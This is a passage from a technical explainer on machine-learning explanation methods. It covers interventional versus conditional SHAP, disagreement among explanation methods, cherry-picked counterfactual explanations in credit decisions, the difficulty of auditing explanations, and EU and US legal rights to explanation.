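SHAP needs the expected output when only the features in a set $S$ are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The interventional version, also called marginal SHAP, draws the missing features from the dataset without regard to the known ones. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

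Here $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ are the missing features. The two versions agree if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to calculate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for decision trees, use the interventional formula by default.

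Suppose $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. Both have a mean of 0, and both equal 2 in the case being explained. The model is $f = x_1$, so it doesn't use $x_2$. In both interventional and conditional SHAP, the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known and 2 when $x_1$ is known. The two methods differ when only $x_2$ is known. Interventional SHAP fills in $x_1$ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0, so the expected output is 0. Conditional SHAP uses only cases where $x_2=2$, and $x_1$ is also 2 in those cases, so the expected output is 2.

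Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known, interventional SHAP gives $x_1$ a value of ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2 and $x_2$ a value of ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0. Conditional SHAP gives each feature ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 1. Other models that output 2 for this case compare as follows:

| Model | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
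| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $3x_1-2x_2$ | (6, −4) | (1, 1) |

The interventional values correctly show which features each formula uses. An engineer needs this information to predict what will happen if the source of $x_2$ breaks, and conditional SHAP cannot provide it. The conditional values are all the same because the four models give the same output in every case that can occur. Someone who cares only about those cases may find this more sensible than the values 6 and −4, which describe two large opposing effects that no real case could separate.

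### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is right in principle and not just a convenient approximation. A program's inputs cause its output, however the real things they measure affect one another. Setting one input leaves the others unchanged, so the missing ones should come from their ordinary distribution. In their view, attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional formula more accurately make it worse, because it can then credit features that the model ignores.

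They also tested both versions on linear models, and the interventional one came much closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what interventional SHAP calculates for a linear model. The experiment therefore adds little independent support for their argument. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management because impossible inputs can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

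Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because for such a model the interventional values measure the effect of making this change. The ranking would help a real applicant only if she could change one feature without changing the others, which the toy bank's applicant could not do when she changed jobs.

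Conditional SHAP did better in Chen and colleagues' second experiment. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Interventional SHAP gives no credit to the dropped genes, even if some of them are among the 40. Conditional SHAP shares the credit within each group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would prefer the longer list of candidates.

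Because conditional SHAP splits credit among correlated features, it can also assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model. Body mass index received some of the credit because it is correlated with the other features, and they received less. The researchers suggest that auditors could use this property to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an attribute it is not supposed to use.

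Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, took a network that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They continued training it with a penalty for any change in the output when a person's recorded sex changed and everything else stayed the same. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Its interventional SHAP value for sex was zero, but its conditional value was similar to the old network's.

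The zero correctly describes the formula, because changing the entry for sex doesn't change the output. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network now treats men and women alike. A positive conditional value doesn't prove discrimination either, because any feature correlated with something the model uses can have one. It only gives the auditor a reason to investigate. A dishonest developer can exploit interventional SHAP more directly. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, so that the explanations looked fair.

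Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. One has the problem of impossible inputs, and the other, conditional SHAP, has the less obvious problem that its values depend on how many copies of a feature the analyst includes. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent with a mean of 0, both equal 2, and the model multiplies them to get 4. Neither feature changes the expected output without the other, so they receive 2 each. The analyst then adds $C$, an exact copy of $B$, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In two thirds of the possible orderings, $A$ comes after $B$ or $C$ and gets the full 4, so its value rises to 2.67, while $B$ and $C$ get 0.67 each. If $B$ is a protected attribute and $C$ is a harmless feature that happens to match it, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different results depending on whether they include $C$.

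### How often correlation makes explanations wrong

Frye and colleagues also measured how often each version is wrong on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden value, which is either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every case correctly. An outlier is unusual because its first five features disagree with the rest, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five received the five largest values.

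Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate at every noise level. The interventional version fails because it creates new outliers. For example, it may keep a few features close to 1 and fill in the others from a case where everything is close to 0. The detector correctly flags this mixture as abnormal, which distorts the comparison meant to show which features made the original case abnormal.

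This is strong evidence against using interventional SHAP to explain outlier detectors, which are designed to react to unusual combinations of feature values. It is weaker evidence about other models, because few real datasets have 20 features that all measure the same thing. The test also favored the conditional version, because the researchers had written the formula that generated the data and could sample from the correct distribution. In practice, users would have to estimate that distribution.

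In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank's model review division reported a larger simulation with much weaker correlations. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. In the correlated dataset, the median absolute correlation was about 0.20 and a few pairs were more strongly correlated, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

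Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls after shuffling a feature's values. They compared each ranking with the true weights, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, and repeated everything 500 times. With independent features, agreement for the top ten features was close to 1. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

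Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they scored the rankings against the process that generated the data, not against the fitted models. If $x_2$ is a near copy of $x_1$ and the outcome depends only on $x_1$, a model that learns $(x_1+x_2)/2$ will predict almost as well as one that learns $x_1$. An explanation that gives the two features equal credit describes this model correctly, yet they would count it as an error. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from what the models learned. A linear regression would help to separate this from errors in the explanations, because the explanations can be compared directly with its fitted coefficients. With 50,000 rows and mostly weak correlations, those coefficients should also be close to the true weights unless the noise is very large.

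There is good evidence that models differ in how much they rely on each correlated feature. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, retrained models on the same data with different random seeds and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model, income ranks above the ratio of debt to income in about half of the retrained models and below it in the rest. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete when features are collinear, meaning so closely related that they can stand in for each other. In their analysis of gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree happens to use receives $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of an equally useful partner, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, the factor is about 2.8.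 SHAP correctly shows which feature each model relies on more, but this depends on chance in training.

### From the model to the world

The Bank Underground simulation is still a fair test of what many people use explanations for. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data, not just the model. One paper used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to identify what satisfies hotel guests.

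Inferring from an explanation how a feature relates to the outcome can fail even if the model is perfect and the explanation is faithful. Suppose a model calculates the weight of a lorry's load by subtracting the lorry's empty weight from its loaded weight, and the empty weight is uncorrelated with the load. The model still uses the empty weight, so interventional SHAP correctly gives it a negative value for every lorry heavier than average when empty. A reader who took this as a fact about lorries would wrongly conclude that heavier ones carry lighter loads. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and Afroogh and colleagues list suppressors among the reasons why explanations highlight features unrelated to the outcome. Conditional SHAP does not solve the problem, because the empty weight adds information about the load once the loaded weight is known.

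Wang and colleagues measured how often such inferences fail by simulating data with known relationships. They checked whether explanations gave the right direction for a feature's effect and the right order of importance. Explanations did reasonably well on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted accurately. Of the data properties they varied, correlation between features harmed the explanations most. Correlation also distorts older importance scores. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports simulations of random forests in which pure noise features received the highest scores when some features were more strongly correlated than others.

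Better models and more faithful explanations would reduce these errors, but *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, by Oh and Jin, argues that they could never justify the inference by themselves. A model can predict well, and an explanation can describe it faithfully, even if the phenomenon has a different structure from the model. The lorry example supports this argument, as does the table of four models that predict equally well but have different formulas. Oh and Jin allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by other means. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations as a practical check. In their simulations, agreement between the explanations was a good sign that the order of importance was right.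 Agreement doesn't protect against suppressors, since every accurate model of the lorries would subtract the empty weight.

*Null importance* (2026) recommends starting from the scientific question and stating what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. The empty weight is irrelevant if the question is whether it predicts the load by itself, but relevant if the question is whether it improves a prediction that already uses the loaded weight. The researcher has to choose between these meanings of "irrelevant" before an importance score can support a claim.

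### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated features as a group. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as one feature, both versions of SHAP give the group 2 in every row of the table, because the calculation never separates them. Cickovic and Serafino recommend groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, but they admit that defining good groups among many correlated features can be a research project in itself. Impossible inputs can still arise if the groups depend on each other. Grouping also discards detail that some users need. For example, an auditor who groups sex with its stand-ins cannot tell whether the model uses the recorded sex or something related to it.

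Calculating conditional values requires estimating how every set of features depends on every other set. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets, or about a million for 20 features. Frye and colleagues developed two shortcuts. One trains a generative model to fill in missing features realistically, and the other trains a second network to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. On measurements of shellfish, the mean squared error of the estimated outputs was 0.065 with interventional filling, 0.029 with the generative model and 0.020 with the second network. The second network also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative approach.

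*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a weakness in the second shortcut. If the network is flexible enough, it memorises the training cases. When a case has feature values that occur nowhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the case, so every feature receives the same credit. Careful sampling avoids this but can require 10 to 100 times as many runs of the model.

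Conditional estimates also vary from run to run. In a test on diabetes data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), two runs for the same patient and model agreed on the three most important features 84% of the time with conditional SHAP and 77% with interventional SHAP. The settings differed in other ways too, so the gap may not be due to conditioning. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, two packages that estimate conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, did not provide confidence intervals with proven coverage as of September 2026. A user therefore cannot easily tell whether a small difference in importance between two features is real.

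Changing the model may be faster than calculating conditional SHAP values. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Ordinary interventional SHAP then recovered about as many true genes as conditional SHAP had. Fitting the new model took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation had taken six hours on a laptop. This option suits a researcher who can choose the model, but not an auditor examining an existing one.

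Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the interventional calculation but discard unrealistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, averages only over inputs that fall in a region $\mathcal{Z}$ where real data lie:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X\in\mathcal{Z}\big]$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets the known features by hand. Outputs outside $\mathcal{Z}$ have no influence, so a developer cannot hide discrimination there. The method needs a classifier that can tell realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, and the explanation is only as good as that classifier. The method also cannot separate nearly identical features. If $x_2$ is almost a copy of $x_1$, the only realistic inputs with $x_2=2$ have $x_1$ close to 2, so the result for $f=x_1$ is again about (1, 1).

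Yeh and colleagues instead multiply each output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs have little influence. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features and the model is $\exp(x_1^2/2)$, multiplying by the density cancels the model's dependence on $x_1$. When the comparison inputs come from the data, $x_1$ then receives no credit, although it is the only feature the model uses.

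Other remedies use knowledge of how the features cause each other. Kumar and colleagues discuss asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orderings that put causes before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, all four models in the table receive (2, 0), including the one that uses only $x_2$. This result is reasonable for a question about root causes but misleading for an engineer. The method also needs causal knowledge that few projects have. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the causal graph from the data, which adds another possible source of error.

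*RelShap* (2026) requires only the formulas that engineers used to calculate some features from others. In Kumar and colleagues' example, it would set $X_3$ to 6 whenever the first two features were known. It can still produce impossible inputs. When only $X_3$ is known, the method draws the first two features from their ordinary distribution, so their product may not be 6. In the linear example in *RelShap*, half of the calculated feature's credit moves to the feature it came from.

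Users are unlikely to notice these problems from the explanations alone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one version of SHAP the clearest of those they compared. This version draws the missing features separately, ignoring even the correlations among them, so it produces more impossible inputs than ordinary interventional SHAP.

### Deleted words, pixels and time steps

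Neighbouring words, pixels and sensor readings depend on each other at least as much as the columns of a table, so removing some of them also creates off-distribution inputs. To explain a prediction about a film review, LIME may delete so many words that the rest is no longer a sentence. If a method replaces an hour of heart-rate readings with zeros, a model may treat the gap as a cardiac arrest. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels as a dog. If a method blacks out parts of a dog photograph, the black pixels keep the output high, so the explanation understates the importance of those parts. Tests that evaluate explanations by deleting the highest-ranked features have the same problem.

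Filling the gaps with realistic content is a possible remedy here too. Frye and colleagues explained a network that recognises handwritten digits. Interventional SHAP combined pixels from different digits into shapes that resembled no digit, and its maps were faint and scattered. Conditional SHAP, which fills the gaps with realistic content, produced maps that clearly showed the pen strokes. These maps are more plausible, but this does not show that they are more faithful, since a map can highlight strokes because the images share them, even if the network does not rely on them.

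## Why do methods disagree, and why does that matter when a decision is contested?

Explanation methods make different assumptions, so they often give different answers for the same prediction. This happens even with the toy bank's rule. By gradient, employment ranks first, at 5 points per year against 1 point per £1,000 of income. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value, which gives 30 for income and 5 for employment, so income ranks first. Both calculations are correct. An engineer who sees both can work out which one is relevant to her question, but an applicant who receives only one can't tell that the other exists.

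### Measuring disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

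Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Suppose a bank with a larger model uses two methods to explain a refusal, and they rank five features as follows. The signs show whether each feature raised or lowered the score.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employment (−) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Postcode (−) |
| 3 | Savings (+) | Age (+) |
| 4 | Postcode (−) | Savings (+) |
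| 5 | Age (+) | Employment (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that the two lists have in common, or $|T_A \cap T_B|/k$, where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of top features. Here the top threes share only income, so feature agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both lists. Income does, so sign agreement is also 1/3. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Income is second in one and first in the other, so rank agreement is 0. Signed rank agreement requires both the same sign and the same position, so it is also 0.

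The other two measures compare features that the user selects. If an applicant cares about employment, income and savings, the methods agree on the order of only one of the three pairs, with both ranking income above savings. Pairwise rank agreement is therefore 1/3. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is −0.5.

A high feature agreement score can mean little when a dataset has few features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on one dataset that has only seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would score about 0.71 on average.

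### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on criminal risk scores, German credit records, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling approximation to SHAP), plain gradients, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network predicting risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the credit data, which has 20 features.

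Disagreement was even worse on text. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. Comparing a handful of regions is a much easier test than comparing thousands of pixels, so the 0.90 is weak evidence that LIME and KernelSHAP generally agree on images.

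In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how new it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Someone choosing by intuition could have discarded that explanation as odd.

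Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, and five had no way of resolving them. Krishna and colleagues combine these groups to report that 86% resolved disagreements arbitrarily or not at all. With so few participants, the exact percentage matters less than the fact that only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

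### Where the disagreements come from

Much of the disagreement between explanation methods may arise because they correctly measure different quantities. In experiments on tabular data by Krishna and colleagues, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A linear model would produce the same split without any error, because gradients and SmoothGrad both give the slope for each feature, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros both give the slope times the feature's value. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors, but such errors cannot be the whole cause of the disagreement.

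The choice of baseline can also change the explanation, as the toy bank's two comparison groups showed. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) built a dataset with two groups of people and calculated interventional SHAP values for one member of the first group. When they compared her with her own group, one feature received almost all the credit, but when they compared her with everyone, the other feature did.

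For methods that fit a line, the size of the neighbourhood matters as much. Take the model $f(x)=x^3-3x$ and the input 0. Fitting a line to points spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$ gives a slope of

$$\tfrac{3}{5}a^2 - 3$$

With $a=1$ the slope is −2.4, and with $a=3$ it is +2.4. Two users who used these values would disagree about whether the feature raises or lowers the output, even though they had the same model, input and method.

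LIME, the usual approximations to SHAP and many counterfactual searches also draw random samples, so changing the random seed can change their results. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the results to stabilize, such as 3,000 altered copies of the input per explanation for LIME on tabular data. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement they found, but it adds to disagreement when users draw fewer samples.

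The choice of model also affects the explanation. Many models can fit the same data about equally well while using different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two models made the same prediction for 94% of test cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. On German credit data, they used a boosted-tree model to generate counterfactuals for a typical applicant. Fewer than half of these also worked on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision.

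Even if each explanation is faithful to its own model, the reasons an applicant receives can depend on which model the bank uses, when both models would refuse her. Switching models could therefore change the advice she gets, though the advice would be equally accurate either way.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

A developer debugging a model can tolerate disagreement between methods. She can run several, treat each result as a hypothesis, and test it by changing the model's inputs. A misleading explanation wastes her time, but she has no reason to prefer the explanation that makes the model look best. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and consider post-hoc explanations useful there and in scientific research.

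Bordt and colleagues begin their argument against using explanations to settle disputes with a conflict of interest. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to show that the bank discriminated against her. The bank writes the explanation and knows that she may use it as evidence. She can contest the decision or improve her next application only if the explanation is true, but the bank gains most from an explanation that nobody can challenge. Bordt and colleagues accept that a long relationship would give the bank a reason to be truthful, because she would eventually stop trusting it if its explanations were false, but the bank has much less reason to be truthful about a single loan application.

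They then argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, even for an expert who can read all of its code. This is too strong for some questions. For example, anyone who can run the model can find out whether it would have approved the same application with a different entry for sex. But there is no single answer to how much each feature contributed until someone chooses a method, a baseline and a way to handle missing features, and in a dispute the bank makes these choices.

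A bank explaining a credit decision can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison data. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data. An outsider can rule out a method that ignores the model, but cannot show that SHAP was right and LIME wrong. Reading the source code would expose crude manipulation, but it would not show that the bank should have used a random forest instead of a linear regression when both predict well. The bank can therefore calculate several accurate explanations and send the most convenient one. It can do this without lying and without disguising a biased model, which Slack and colleagues did to make LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

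Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner of the bank must be able to query the model even to check that the explanations relate to its decisions. An examiner with that access can test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. This is good advice for the examiner, but explanations can still be useful to applicants, who cannot query the model and need to know what to do next.

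Explanations might also save an examiner work. In *XAudit*'s (2022) experiments, every type of explanation studied significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case theory was much less encouraging. *XAudit* leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future work, so its results apply to an honest provider, while Bordt and colleagues are concerned with a provider that has reasons to mislead.

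### Fixing the method in advance

An obvious remedy is to make the bank commit to a method before it sees any results. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examined how far this would help. They first define cherry-picking. A provider has a set of models $\mathcal{F}$, a set of explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$ and a scoring rule $u$ that ranks explanations, for example by how few features they change. For an input $x$, the available explanations are

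$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x) : f\in\mathcal{F},\ A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $A$ gives for model $f$. An explanation is cherry-picked if another one in this set ranks higher under the provider's own rule, with ties broken in a fixed way.

In their example, a lender called Bob refuses a loan to Alice. He tells her the model would have accepted her with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and she gets the loan after following his advice. But the model would also have accepted her if her recorded gender had been male. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own rule he should have told her about gender.

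Bob could avoid detection by choosing the rule for selecting a counterfactual after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues describe a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual changes two features, raising her income to €28,000 and changing her gender to male. Another changes three, giving her an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the explanation uses the first. If the rule is to minimise the distance after rescaling each feature, it uses the second, which has a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first, and gender is no longer mentioned. Both rules are standard, and an auditor who sees only the stated rule cannot tell when Bob chose it.

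The researchers tested this on US census data with a random forest and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals. Their provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, an auditor who reran the code could see that some explanations were not the best available. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, although eight of the first 100 would have exposed the provider.

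That auditor had the code, the model and the random seeds. An auditor without the seeds might look for explanations that are worse than usual, but this is unreliable too. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better by that measure. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and a search over fewer features can happen to find a simpler one.

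Applicants who pooled their explanations would have even less evidence to work with, unless they knew that the model was simple. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model with income and gender as its only features. In such a model, raising income moves everyone's score in the same direction, so the claim must be false if the explanations imply that a higher income would get one woman accepted and one man refused. A flexible neural network could produce both explanations, so if the bank claimed to use one, the applicants could conclude nothing from the same evidence.

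Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose every setting, use random seeds declared in advance, and follow standards that regulators set for each industry. A standard set by someone else would stop Bob from choosing a rule after seeing the results. A rule he sets himself gives weaker protection, because an auditor can confirm that it produces the reported explanations but not that he never tried others. Unless the standard also covers models, he can still choose between equally accurate ones. The standard also needs to require a test that matches what regulators want to know. For example, they can require lenders to test directly whether changing gender alone would reverse a decision, although this would miss a model that relies on stand-ins for gender.

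### How many cases an auditor needs

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases an auditor needs just to check whether the explanations match the model's decisions. Their auditor cannot choose the inputs. She sees a random sample of people, the decision for each, and the explanation each received.

In this framework, a local explanation is a region around a person and a simple rule meant to predict the model's decisions there. An anchor fits this definition exactly. Gradients and LIME fit it loosely, as straight-line approximations near the input, while SHAP does not fit because its values come with no clear region or rule. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share $\gamma$ of the people in its region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad.

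She can check an explanation only against other people who fall inside its region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain nobody else from it. The crucial quantity is therefore the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, apart from constants and logarithms, an auditor can succeed with

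$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the relative margin of error allowed on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_2$ is the margin on the final estimate. If every region covers at least 1% of applicants, $\gamma$ is 10% and $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.1, the second term is already a million.

They also proved that no auditor can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$. For any auditor and almost any population with a continuous feature, there are a model and a set of simple explanations for which the auditor fails at least a third of the time if she has fewer than about $1/(\varepsilon\lambda^{1-c\varepsilon})$ cases, where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two margins and $c$ is a constant. For small fixed margins, this number grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

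The region where a linear rule accurately describes a model can become extremely small as the number of features $d$ grows. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model accepts points on the inner and outer spheres and rejects points on the middle one. Any linear rule applied within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With 20 features, $3^{1-d}$ is less than one in a billion.

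Few real datasets look like nested spheres, and the lower bound concerns the worst model for each auditor, so neither result shows that every audit needs this many cases. When a table has few features, anchors can cover large parts of it, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider them auditable there. The results are most relevant to journalists or campaign groups who collect explanations from the public. An auditor who can query the model can avoid the problem by creating many realistic cases inside one region. Passing such an audit would still be only a minimum requirement. Bob's explanation to Alice was true of his model, so no check of its accuracy would have caught him.

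### What the law asks for

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's interpretation of this right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

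That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a counterfactual alone may not satisfy the rest of the ruling. In his letter, Bob told Alice what would have changed the result but not that he had used her gender. A list of SHAP values could include gender, but it would describe one result and not the procedure that produced it. Either could form part of a lawful answer if the company also stated which data the model used.

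The European Union's AI Act includes a right to explanation that was not in the draft Bordt and colleagues analysed. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including credit scoring, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that it matters only to people who have no such right under data protection law. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues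 that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Applicants may not be able to rely on this right before 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's timetable, under which most provisions, including Article 86, apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and an amendment signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the classification rules to December 2027 for systems on the Act's list. Even then, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

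Under the official commentary on American credit law, a refusal notice must give true reasons but need not explain how they counted against the applicant. A bank that copied the top four features from conditional SHAP into a notice could give a false reason, because the model might not use some of them. Interventional SHAP avoids that error, but its ranking still depends on the comparison group.

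| Rule | What the person should learn | What the provider can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, after C-203/22 | Which personal data the system used, and how | Which alternative results to mention |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How to decide which elements are the main ones |
| US credit rules | The principal reasons for refusal | The comparison group, and so the order of the reasons |

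All three rule out invented reasons, but none prescribes an explanation method, so a provider can still choose which true reasons to give. The European ruling offers some protection against this. If a company withholds information as a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can therefore examine details of the system that the company left out of its explanation.

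## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

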